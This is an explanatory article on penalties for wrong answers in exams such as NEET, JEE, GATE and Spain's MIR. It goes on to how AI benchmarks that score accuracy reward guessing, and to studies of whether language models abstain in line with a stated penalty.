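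GATE also has questions on which candidates must select every right option and no wrong one. IIT Kanpur gives no partial credit for these and deducts nothing for wrong answers. Four options allow 15 possible selections, so if all are equally likely, a random choice has a 1 in 15 chance of being right. On a two-mark question, that guess is worth 0.13 marks on average, compared with zero when there is a single right answer. JAM, the entrance exam for master's degrees in science, has ten such questions, so a candidate who guesses on all of them gains about 1.3 marks out of 100 on average. When lucky guesses are this unlikely, leaving out the penalty has little effect on scores.

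### Why exams with large fields keep the rule

The marking rules for NEET, JEE Main and GATE state the deductions but not the reasons for them. The most likely reasons come from how institutions use the scores. NEET has nearly 2.5 million candidates a year for about 108,000 places to study medicine, or roughly 23 per place (The Pioneer, *NEET UG 2027 to be held as computer-based test over 6 days*, 2026). In Turkey, 2,255,076 people took the 2026 entrance exam (Council of Higher Education, *2026 Higher Education Institutions Examination (YKS) Results Announced*, 2026).

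With 2.5 million candidates taking NEET, ties are a practical problem. If the exam counted only right answers, there would be 181 possible scores, from 0 to 180, and an even spread would put about 13,800 candidates on each. With 4 marks for a right answer and 1 off for a wrong one, there are 895 possible totals, and an even spread would put about 2,800 candidates on each. Real scores bunch together, so many totals will have far more candidates than that, but the penalty still lets the agency separate candidates more finely.

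The extra totals are possible only because some candidates leave questions blank. If everyone answered all 180 questions, there would again be just 181 possible scores, in steps of five marks. Suppose two candidates each get 150 right. One leaves the remaining 30 blank and scores 600, while the other gets them wrong and scores 570. The penalty ranks them by their number of errors, which partly reflects false beliefs and partly luck and temperament, so the finer ranking isn't necessarily more accurate.

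JEE Main also uses wrong answers to break ties. When candidates have the same total and the same score in every subject, the one with fewer wrong answers in proportion to right ones ranks higher. For example, a candidate with 16 right and none wrong in each subject scores 64 marks per subject, the same as a candidate with 17 right and 4 wrong. The first candidate wins the tie despite answering three fewer questions correctly overall. An answer with a 20% chance of being right does not change the expected total, but it is more likely to hurt than help in a tie.

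Cutoffs are another reason to keep luck out of scores, but a neutral penalty, which makes the average gain from guessing zero, does this poorly. Suppose two candidates in the Indian civil service preliminary exam each have 20 questions on which they have no idea. A candidate 5 marks below the cutoff will fail if they leave all 20 blank but has a 21% chance of passing if they guess, so they are better off guessing. A candidate 5 marks above the cutoff will pass if they leave them blank but has a 23% chance of failing if they guess.

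Candidates can't follow this advice exactly because the cutoff depends on how others do, so they don't know it during the exam. Someone who feels they are doing badly can still apply the advice roughly. A larger deduction would make guessing less attractive by lowering the average score it produces. Estimates by Akyol and colleagues suggest that it would also make the Turkish ranking more precise, though the estimates may not hold if many candidates are overconfident.

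A deduction also makes mistakes in the answer key more harmful to candidates. A NEET candidate whose right answer is marked wrong because of a faulty key loses the 4 marks they earned and 1 more as a penalty. Exams that separate candidates by small margins therefore need a good way to correct the key. The civil service notice reproduced in IASExamPortal's *UPSC IAS (Pre.) Exam 2026 Notification Released* announces the penalty and gives candidates five days to challenge questions and answers.

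The rule probably also persists because people are used to it. Candidates and coaching companies prepare for these exams over several years, and a change would disrupt their plans and make results harder to compare with earlier ones. When the National Testing Agency held a second NEET in 2026, it kept the same marks and the same deduction for wrong answers, NDTV reports. EdexLive's *JEE Main 2027 vs 2026* (2026) compares the bulletins for the two years and finds changes mostly in registration and none in the basic structure of the exam.

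Reform of NEET has focused on security and on whether to move the exam from paper to computers. Jagran Josh's *NEET UG 2027 Pattern* reports that a government task force is still considering the move to computers. If the exam were split into several sessions with different questions, the agency would have to adjust scores for difficulty. A single mark can decide whether someone gets a place, so a small error in the adjustment could matter as much as a few guesses.

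### What changed when Dutch medical schools dropped it

The Dutch progress test had one of the strongest reasons to penalize wrong answers, because first-year students couldn't have known most of the answers. The adaptive version, which dropped the "don't know" option in 2022, works more simply if students answer every question, because the computer uses each answer to choose the next question. It also gives weaker students easier questions, so they should have to guess blindly less often.

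Adaptive testing removes much of the reason for a penalty without requiring candidates to judge their own knowledge. It needs a large bank of questions of known difficulty and a computer for every candidate. This is manageable for a few thousand medical students but much harder for an exam that over two million candidates take on a single afternoon.

Chile's national exam stopped deducting marks for wrong answers without becoming adaptive, and the gender gaps there narrowed afterward. Exam boards in India and Turkey could do the same, although simulations suggest that this would hardly change the gender balance in Turkey.

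### Whether a medical exam should punish confident errors

Another reason medical educators want penalties is that doctors need to recognize what they don't know. A doctor who does can look it up, order a test or ask a colleague, while one who is confidently wrong may give a harmful treatment. On this view, leaving a question blank and answering it wrongly reflect different habits, and an exam that scores them the same misses a difference that matters to patients.

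How well a penalty captures this depends on its size. Suppose three candidates take an exam of 200 four-option questions, and each knows 150 of the answers. The cautious one has no idea about the other 50 and leaves them blank. The guesser has no idea either but answers at random. The misinformed one holds false beliefs about all 50 and answers confidently. These are their average scores.

| Penalty | Cautious | Guesser | Misinformed |
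|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 162.5 | 150 |
| 1/3 | 150 | 150 | 133.3 |
| 1 | 150 | 125 | 100 |

Critics of number-right scoring object that, without a penalty, the cautious candidate gets the same score as the misinformed one. Spain's MIR uses the neutral penalty, which gives the cautious candidate a higher score than the misinformed one but the same score as the guesser.

If candidates who know nothing always guess, the neutral penalty also does not weigh false beliefs more heavily. The guesser's lead over the misinformed candidate grows from 12.5 points without a penalty to 16.7 points with one, but only because the scale changes. Of the three rules, only the full-point penalty puts the cautious candidate ahead of the guesser, and it carries the usual risk to timid candidates.

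Even a full-point penalty is a poor model of medical decisions. Answering becomes worthwhile above 50% confidence under that penalty and above 25% under the neutral one, but the confidence a doctor needs depends on the case. If a wrong treatment does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the doctor should be more than 90% sure before giving it. If the treatment is harmless and waiting is dangerous, a low probability may be enough. Exams also never score a blank below zero, although doing nothing can injure a patient.

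Even with a penalty, an answer sheet doesn't record confidence, so an examiner can't tell whether a wrong answer came from a false belief or an unlucky guess. Certainty-based marking, which asks students how sure they are of each answer, would show the difference. A medical school could then count high-certainty errors separately from the score, so that a good total wouldn't hide a dangerous pattern. The school would still need to check whether students who overstate their certainty on an exam also do so with patients.

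There appears to be little direct evidence on this point. The Dutch comparison by van Wijk and colleagues used a later test of knowledge and had no data on how students treated patients. Their finding that formula scores underrated cautious students also weakens the argument that leaving questions blank shows good judgment.

Researchers could test the argument with Thurstone's method, which bases the deduction on how well wrong answers predict an outcome, such as supervisors' ratings, complaints or patients' results. If doctors with more wrong answers did worse in practice than doctors with the same number of right answers but fewer wrong ones, there would be some support for a deduction, and the data could help set its size.

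Such a study needs an exam on which people leave blanks, because otherwise the number of wrong answers adds no information to the number of right ones. The USMLE's records are therefore of little use, since its candidates have no reason to skip a question. Spain has more suitable records, because MIR candidates can leave blanks and then train in hospitals. But the exam also decides which specialty and hospital they can choose, so researchers would have to separate the effect of the doctor from the effect of the post.

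Without that evidence, the case for a penalty is weaker in licensing than in selection. Residency exams are used to rank people for a limited number of posts, so removing some luck from the ranking has value in itself, while licensing exams are used to decide whether each person knows enough to practice safely. Frary advised against formula scoring for most exams of this kind, and a board can keep lucky guessers out with the other remedies Foley suggests.

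## How AI benchmarks have borrowed exam scoring rules

Most AI benchmarks use number-right scoring, as the SAT now does. A model that abstains, by saying it does not know or declining to answer, therefore scores the same as one that answers wrongly. Some researchers want benchmarks to deduct points for errors, as many exams do. Others have tested models with exam formats designed for people, which ask test-takers to eliminate wrong options, state how certain they are, or assign a probability to each option.

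### Why accuracy rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published in September 2025, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech argued for deducting points for wrong answers. They define a hallucination as a plausible but false statement. As an example, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

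Kalai and colleagues trace errors such as wrong birthdays partly to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. A model can't work out a birthday from other facts, because birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but they argue that this only partly succeeds because developers want high benchmark scores and guessing raises them.

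Because accuracy doesn't penalize errors, any answer that might be right scores higher on average than abstaining. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 600 questions on a test of 1,000. One abstains on the remaining 400, while the other guesses and gets 10% of them right, finishing with 640 right and 360 wrong.

| Penalty | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 640 |
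| 1 | 600 | 280 |
| 3 | 600 | -440 |

Without a penalty, the guesser ranks higher despite its 360 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates each response from 1 to 10. Even under its instructions, an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair response that contains a hallucination. Several of the other benchmarks also use a language model to mark answers, and it may occasionally mark a wrong answer as correct, which further encourages guessing.

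Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn a point when the search finds nothing useful. According to OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are impossible to answer.

The argument shows that accuracy scores favor guessing, but not how many hallucinations this causes. The preprint acknowledges that some hallucinations come from falsehoods in the training text. A model that has learned a common misconception may be confident in it, like a student who was taught the material wrongly, and a penalty then won't stop it from answering.

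### Putting the penalty in the prompt

Some hallucination tests already deduct points for errors. Kalai and colleagues want to change the mainstream benchmarks instead, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software. They think a few specialized tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. They also cite Stanford's annual AI Index report, which noted in 2025 that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to catch on.

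Their other proposal is an open rubric, which is a prompt that includes the scoring rule. They tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and that a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses t/(1-t) points and "I don't know" earns zero.

The preprint suggests thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and lists their penalties as 1, 2 and 9. The second penalty should be 3, because 0.75/0.25 is 3. With a penalty of 2, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 67%. If a benchmark copied the mistake, a model that followed the 75% instruction would abstain when its chance of being right was between 67% and 75%, which would lower its expected score by up to a quarter of a point per question.

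When the prompt doesn't state the penalty, developers have to guess how cautious to make their models, and no imperfect model can be best under every penalty. In the example above, the guesser scores higher with no penalty and lower with a penalty of 1. A model that is told the penalty can guess in the first case and abstain in the second, so it can match the better score in both. In 1953, the College Board similarly feared that vague advice about guessing would favor bolder candidates.

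Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does in practice, but that harm varies with the task and the user. Kalai and colleagues therefore accept a somewhat arbitrary or even random threshold, as long as the prompt states it. Students might likewise reasonably object if an exam didn't tell them the size of the penalty.

"Behavioral calibration" is the preprint's term for abstaining whenever the chance of being right is below the stated threshold. (One sentence in the preprint reverses this.) Testers can check for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a probability. At a threshold of 75%, more than three quarters of a model's answers should be right. A model could also pass by answering only the easiest questions, so testers need to look at how many it answers too. The preprint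 leaves open whether existing models behave this way.

Georgia Tech's *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations* announces a Nature article of that name by the same four researchers. According to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, a guide to the article's code, they gave four frontier models all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. They varied the instructions about abstaining and kept the questions the same, so any change in behavior is easier to attribute to the instructions.

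A heavy penalty makes such a test less precise. If a model answers all 4,326 questions and gets half of them right, its accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. With a 9-point penalty, a right answer and a wrong one differ by 10 points instead of 1, so the standard error is ten times as large, or nearly 8 points per 100 questions. The scores of two models that answer most questions would then need to differ by a lot before testers could be confident which was better.

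### What the exam precedents support

As precedents for penalizing wrong answers, Kalai and colleagues cite India's JEE, NEET and GATE, the AMC contests in the United States, and "US standardized SAT, AP, and GRE tests in earlier years." The last three no longer have a penalty. Kalai and colleagues don't discuss why it was dropped, but the College Board's stated reasons, simplicity and students' fear of giving a reasonable answer, matter to anyone proposing a new penalty.

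The exams that still have such a rule also penalize wrong answers much less than the preprint proposes. Their multiple-choice questions have answering thresholds of 20% or 25%, while the preprint suggests 50% to 90%. These exams show that an examiner can state a scoring rule to a huge number of candidates, but they provide no evidence about how a penalty of 3 or 9 points would work.

Exam deductions mainly offset lucky guesses among a few options. On an open question such as somebody's birthday, a blind guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a penalty of 1/364 of a point would cancel the expected gain from guessing. A penalty of a full point or more needs a different justification, namely that a false answer does more harm than no answer. The closest exam parallel is the argument that medical exams should penalize confident errors, but little direct evidence supports it.

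The preprint also says that test takers often know the confidence threshold above which they should answer. This seems optimistic, because many people in the surveys Frary described misunderstood formula scoring.

Engineers reached the same threshold without relying on exams. In 1970, C. K. Chow published *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, about machines that classify patterns such as printed characters. A machine could reject a character it was unsure of, for instance by leaving it to a person. Suppose a rejection costs r, a misreading costs e and a correct reading costs nothing. If the machine's best guess has probability p of being right, accepting it costs (1-p)e on average, so the machine should accept it when

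p > 1 - r/e

On an exam with penalty L, a blank scores 1 point less than a right answer, and an error scores 1+L points less. The ratio r/e is then 1/(1+L), and Chow's rule becomes p > L/(1+L), the familiar answering threshold. Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold, provided the machine's probabilities are accurate.

Chow's rule gives AI researchers a reason to penalize errors that doesn't depend on how students react to deductions. They still have to decide how much worse an error is than an abstention, and the model has to estimate well how likely it is to be right.

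### Six exam formats tried on 31 models

In August 2026, *Check The Scoreboard* compared number-right scoring with six formats from education. The researchers tested 31 models on 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC (grade-school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). Three models were too slow to finish every format on SuperGPQA.

The formats included formula scoring with an option to abstain, certainty-based marking, probability marking and two versions of elimination. In the sixth, answer-until-correct, the model is told when its answer is wrong and tries again. On a four-option question, it earns 1 point for a correct answer on the first attempt, ⅔ on the second, ⅓ on the third and nothing on the fourth.

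The next table shows how closely each format's ranking matched the number-right ranking on ARC. A value of 1 means the order was identical. The first three rows cover minor changes to the number-right prompt, which the researchers included because models can be sensitive to wording.

| Change | Agreement with number-right ranking |
|---|---|
| Numbers instead of letters for the options | 0.98 |
| Options in a different order | 0.96 |
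| Reworded instructions | 0.93 |
| Certainty-based marking | 0.95 |
| Formula scoring | 0.94 |
| Probability marking | 0.86 |
| Answer-until-correct | 0.86 |
| Elimination, with or without a penalty | 0.80 |

Formula scoring changed the ranking slightly less than rewording the instructions did on ARC, but slightly more on MMLU and SuperGPQA. The published ranks give agreements of about 0.95 on MMLU and 0.96 on SuperGPQA for formula scoring, compared with about 0.99 for the reworded instructions.

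Formula scoring made little difference on ARC and MMLU, largely because the models rarely abstained, and the method can't change the ranking of test-takers who answer every question. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, got 93.8% of the MMLU questions right under number-right scoring. If it had given the same answers under formula scoring, without abstaining, it would have scored 0.917, and its actual score was 0.920.

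The models abstained more on SuperGPQA, but their ranking still barely changed. Many of its questions have ten options, and a wrong answer on these loses only a ninth of a point. The models' accuracy also ranged from 15% to 77%, so fewer models had scores close enough for a small deduction to change their order.

The models that answered nearly every question followed the best strategy for a neutral penalty. On each of ARC and MMLU, six of the ten models that abstained least were GPT models.

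Command R+, a model from Cohere, abstained most often on all three benchmarks and seems to have lost points by doing so. Its 75.1% accuracy on MMLU would have given it a formula score of 0.668 if it had answered every question the same way, but it scored only 0.618. But the new prompt may also have changed some of its answers.

These results are weak evidence about penalties of 1, 3 or 9, because abstaining would then be a model's better choice much more often. In the earlier example of two equally knowledgeable models, a one-point penalty was enough to reverse their order.

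Elimination, probability marking and answer-until-correct changed the rankings more, which the researchers take as evidence that these formats test different abilities. Some of the change, though, probably comes from models failing to follow the response format. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B got 88.5% of the ARC questions right under number-right scoring but scored zero under probability marking, probably because it didn't give its probabilities in the required form.

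One such failure can noticeably affect the comparison. Under probability marking, GLM-4.6 fell from 14th to 30th on ARC, and its fall accounts for more than a third of the disagreement between the two rankings. Poizner and colleagues had warned that human examinees could make similar mistakes with complex formats.

Researchers can also make mistakes when they state the rules. *Check The Scoreboard* describes an elimination rule that, on a four-option question, gives a model 1 point for each wrong option it eliminates and takes away 3 if it eliminates the right answer, but the prompt states a penalty of 4. With the larger penalty, the model should eliminate an option only if that option has less than a 20% chance of being right, instead of less than 25%.

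The researchers also checked which format best predicted the rankings on LLM Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. Answer-until-correct often did best. In a follow-up on ARC with some of the models, it had a correlation of 0.86 with the Arena ranking, compared with 0.79 for number-right scoring. Asking a model to review its answer just once gave a slightly higher correlation of 0.89.

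This tests validity, but people's votes are a poor guide to whether a model should abstain, because someone who doesn't know the answer may prefer a confident false response to an honest "I don't know". Answer-until-correct scoring also requires models to read much more text. On SuperGPQA, the median amount was nearly 29 times as large as under number-right scoring.

### A leaderboard that subtracts errors

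Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a leaderboard with a one-point penalty for wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Citing Kalai and colleagues' argument, they say the penalty makes scores better reflect how useful a model is. The score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so it runs from -100 to 100. A model that always abstains scores zero, and answering a question raises a model's expected score only if its answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

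The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, so they scored below zero, the score a program would get by always abstaining. The questions were deliberately hard for the leading models, so a negative score doesn't mean a model is usually wrong in everyday use.

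Soon afterward, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with a score of 13, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. It got 54% of the questions right and gave wrong answers to 88% of the rest, or about 40% of all the questions.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, and its scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

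Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its score was 46, which is 22 points lower, so 22% of its answers were wrong. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. The next table recalculates both models' scores for other penalties, assuming that changing the penalty would not have changed their answers.

| Penalty | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
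|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | -130 |

Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first under any penalty above about half a point. Claude Fable 5.1 might do much better at the heavier penalties than the table suggests if the prompt stated the penalty and the model abstained more often. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to include the scoring rule.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had the lowest rate at 4%, but it wasn't among the top three on the main score, so it got no more than about half of the questions right. A model could reach a rate of zero by never answering, so the figure is useful only alongside accuracy.

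Both figures count toward the company's general Intelligence Index. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* gives their weights as 10% for accuracy and 5% for the rate of not hallucinating. When a model replaces an abstention with a right answer, its accuracy score rises but its non-hallucination score falls, because the hallucination rate goes up. Suppose a model gets 68 of 100 questions right and 22 wrong and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate is 22 out of 32, or 69%. If it had answered one of those 10 correctly, the rate would be 22 out of 31, or 71%.

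If the index adds the two percentages with these weights, the extra right answer adds 0.10 points for accuracy and subtracts about 0.11 for hallucination, so the model would gain nothing by giving a right answer instead of abstaining. A fixed deduction for each error avoids this problem because a right answer always adds a point and doesn't change the deduction for the other answers.

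## Whether language models adjust their guessing to a stated penalty

An open rubric works only if models act on it, answering fewer questions as the penalty for errors rises. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that small open models barely respond to the stated penalty, while larger ones sometimes respond but don't follow the rule closely. Rewording the prompt often changes how much models abstain more than changing the penalty does.

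### What it takes to follow the rule

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, lists three requirements for following a stated threshold. The model must have the option to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold.

A model can abstain often without adjusting to the threshold. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on 20 questions, an 80% chance on 30 and a 30% chance on 50. It should answer the same 50 questions at thresholds of 50% and 75%, but only 20 at 90%. A model that abstains on 80 questions at every threshold has the right abstention rate at 90%, but at the lower thresholds it withholds 30 answers that would have raised its expected score.

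An unchanged abstention rate can be correct, since the first model should answer the same questions at 50% and 75%. But if a model's estimates stay the same, it should never answer a question at a higher threshold that it declined at a lower one.

### Twelve small models

Moon, an independent researcher, published this study as a preprint in November 2026. Moon tested 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages in the training of OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Moon gave them 1,000 short factual questions and the scoring rule from the *Nature* article, which awards credit for abstaining. At a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer nothing.

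On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model abstained, averaged over the 12 checkpoints.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the added line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

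At the 75% threshold, adding the line to the prompt raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should make models more cautious.

Models that already abstain on 93% of questions have little room to abstain more. Moon also tested four other open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, that had more room to, since they abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line. Their abstention rose by at most 3.4 percentage points between the two thresholds.

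Some of the flat response could be consistent with the rule. The released version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at the 50% threshold, which would be correct if it estimated that nearly all its answers were more likely wrong than right. When Moon told it never to abstain, it got only 32% of those questions right, so its estimates of being right may have been too low for particular questions without being far off on average.

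The reversals are stronger evidence against these models. Without the added line, the average checkpoint made inconsistent decisions across five thresholds on 13.5% of questions, for example declining a question at 75% and answering it at 90%. One checkpoint was inconsistent on 40% of questions. The stated threshold might have changed the model's estimates, or small differences in the prompt might have changed close decisions, but in either case the model was not applying the threshold reliably.

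All 12 checkpoints would have scored better at the 75% threshold by never answering. They averaged between -0.23 and -1.08 points per question on the equivalent scale, where an abstention scores zero and an error loses 3 points. These low scores partly reflect a lack of knowledge, since the checkpoints got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer all of them. A low score alone doesn't distinguish a lack of knowledge from poor decisions about when to answer.

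### The effect of wording

Moon tried several other wordings at the 75% threshold. When the prompt stated the rule as point penalties, the model abstained 24% of the time. The rate was 35% with a paraphrase that listed the points and told the model to reply "I don't know" when it was unsure enough, and 10% with a shorter paraphrase that only told it to abstain. It was 55% when the prompt allowed the model to say "I don't know" but gave no threshold.

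Moon reports that in *I-CALM* (2026), by Zong and colleagues, models' willingness to answer depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. This seems to conflict with Moon's own result, because the threshold in Moon's prompt is also the reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that both results could hold if models respond mainly to whether the prompt rewards abstention at all, and much less to the size of the reward.

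Benchmark designers therefore can't assume that two prompts are interchangeable just because their scoring rules are mathematically equivalent. In hypothetical exams, people's willingness to guess also changed with the wording.

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (October 2026), Kim and Jung tested a case in which abstaining is always right. They removed the correct option from ten-option math questions and let models choose one of the remaining options or abstain. The prompt stated that a right answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 1, as in India's NEET.

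Kim and Jung looked separately at questions that each model had answered correctly every time when the right option was present. After they removed the right option, GPT-5-mini still chose a wrong one on 12.8% of these questions. The rate was 13.1% when they halved the penalty and 13.2% when they doubled it. These prompts also warned that there might be no valid option, and this warning had a larger effect than the size of the penalty. When the prompt gave only the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 23.5% of the time. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the warning reduced the rate from 31.2% to 9.1%.

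This is only a limited test of whether models respond to penalties. With 4 points for a right answer and deductions of half a point, 1 point and 2 points for a wrong one, answering is worthwhile above 11%, 20% and 33% confidence, respectively. A model that is confident in a wrong option should therefore choose it under all three. The warning encourages the model to abstain, but it is also evidence that the best-looking option may be wrong, so part of its effect could be a sensible change in the model's estimates.

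### Models that can judge a bet but don't apply it

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested whether models fail because they can't work out when answering is worth the risk. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, four-option questions with various rewards and penalties. In the most extreme case, a wrong answer lost a point, while a right answer or a refusal earned nothing. The models could gain nothing by answering, yet they refused only 6% to 42% of the questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

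The researchers then presented the same payoffs as a simple gamble, with no science question to answer. Models refused the bet 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently recognize a bad bet, but often didn't when answering a question.

Wu and colleagues describe the task as three steps: answering the question, estimating the chance of being right, and deciding whether answering is worth the risk. They tried putting all the steps in one prompt and giving each step its own prompt. The table shows the six models' average scores on GPQA, where answering every question correctly scores 1 and refusing every question scores 0.

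| Prompt | Right +1, wrong -8 | Right +8, wrong -1 |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring rule | -3.66 | 0.41 |
| Scoring rule | -3.47 | 0.40 |
| Scoring rule and steps in one prompt | -3.43 | 0.39 |
| Separate prompt for each step | -1.31 | 0.36 |

Separate prompts greatly improved scores under the heavy penalty, but models still scored lower than they would have by refusing every question. Under the light penalty, separate prompts lowered scores because models refused questions on which even a random guess would have gained points on average.

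Models calculated the expected score much more often when they had separate prompts. With an 8-point penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 89% confident. In one example, a model that was 95% confident calculated that answering would gain 0.55 points on average, so it answered. In another, a model with the same confidence skipped the calculation and refused to answer because the possible loss was larger than the possible gain.

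Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying, had the same difficulty. Under the 8-point penalty, separate prompts raised o3-mini's GPQA score from -1.74 to -0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from -1.41 to -0.23.

To test the final step more directly, Moon showed each checkpoint its own earlier answers to 50 questions, stated a probability between 20% and 95% that each answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. If the stated probability was 70%, for example, the model should have given the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstained at 90%.

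Moon measured how much the probability of giving the answer fell when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, in cases where the rule required a change, and subtracted any change in cases where the rule required none. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04. When Moon replaced the question and answer with a description of an unnamed quiz question, the average rose to 0.18. Wu and colleagues' models also did better when they were given only the bet.

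A model can score low on this measure even if it switches from abstaining to answering around the right probability, because the switch may be gradual. Moon therefore also estimated the supplied probability at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, this point rose from 55% to 68% for the released OLMo 3 but fell from 11% to 5% for the released Tulu 3. The choices of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 also depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the supplied probability, so the test didn't fully isolate how they compared that probability with the threshold.

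Success on this test did not carry over to real questions either. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the test. But when it had to judge its own answers with the added line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

### Why some larger models do respond

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested GPT-4o, whose size they did not give, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma models with 27 to 671 billion parameters. They converted 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA to multiple choice, with four options each, and first made the models answer all of them. GPT-4o got 63.7% right.

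The researchers then allowed abstention and advised caution, without stating a threshold. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence, estimated from the probabilities it gave the options, predicted whether it abstained much better than the question's difficulty did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

However, only 69.1% of the answers GPT-4o gave were correct. It gave 134 wrong answers, and would have given about 158 if it had abstained on the same number of questions at random. A model can use its confidence to decide when to answer and still avoid few errors.

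Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma's confidence directly. They measured how its internal activity differed between questions where it was more and less confident, then added or subtracted that difference while it processed new questions. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push toward high confidence. This is good evidence that confidence influences abstention in that model, but it doesn't show that the model can apply a threshold that someone else sets.

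In the final part of the experiment, the prompt stated a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. It told models to rate their chance of being right without reporting it, answer if the rating was above the threshold, and otherwise ask an all-knowing model for help. Moon reports that the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%.

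A model following the rule would never abstain at that threshold, because the option it thinks most likely out of four always has at least a 25% chance by its own estimate. The prompt awarded no points for answering, so the offer of help may explain some of the abstentions.

Wording mattered for larger models too. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's result therefore depends on a carefully chosen prompt, and the model might respond differently to the first one a benchmark designer writes.

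The *Nature* case study also found that four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but Moon notes that at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains. The four released small models that Moon ran on similar questions didn't abstain detectably more at 90% than at 75%. Size or general ability probably explains part of this difference. In three model families, the larger version also responded more to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability of being right.

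Size can't be the whole explanation, because Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose. In their test, RiskEval, models are told of penalties of up to 100 points and have to give an answer and a confidence level. The stated confidence also stayed flat, as it should, because a penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is right.

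Differences in how these researchers stated the rule may explain some of the disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues gave the model a percentage threshold and told it to compare its confidence with that number. RiskEval gives only the points, so a model has to work out that answering under a 10-point penalty requires 91% confidence. Its prompt also asks for the model's "best answer", which may encourage answering despite the penalty. But adding an instruction to use its confidence and abstain when unsure made little difference. None of these researchers compared the two ways of stating the rule on the same frontier models, so this explanation is untested.

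The findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can abstain more as the threshold rises and still not follow the threshold. GPT-4o did this in the study by Kumaran and colleagues, as did the frontier models in the *Nature* case study.

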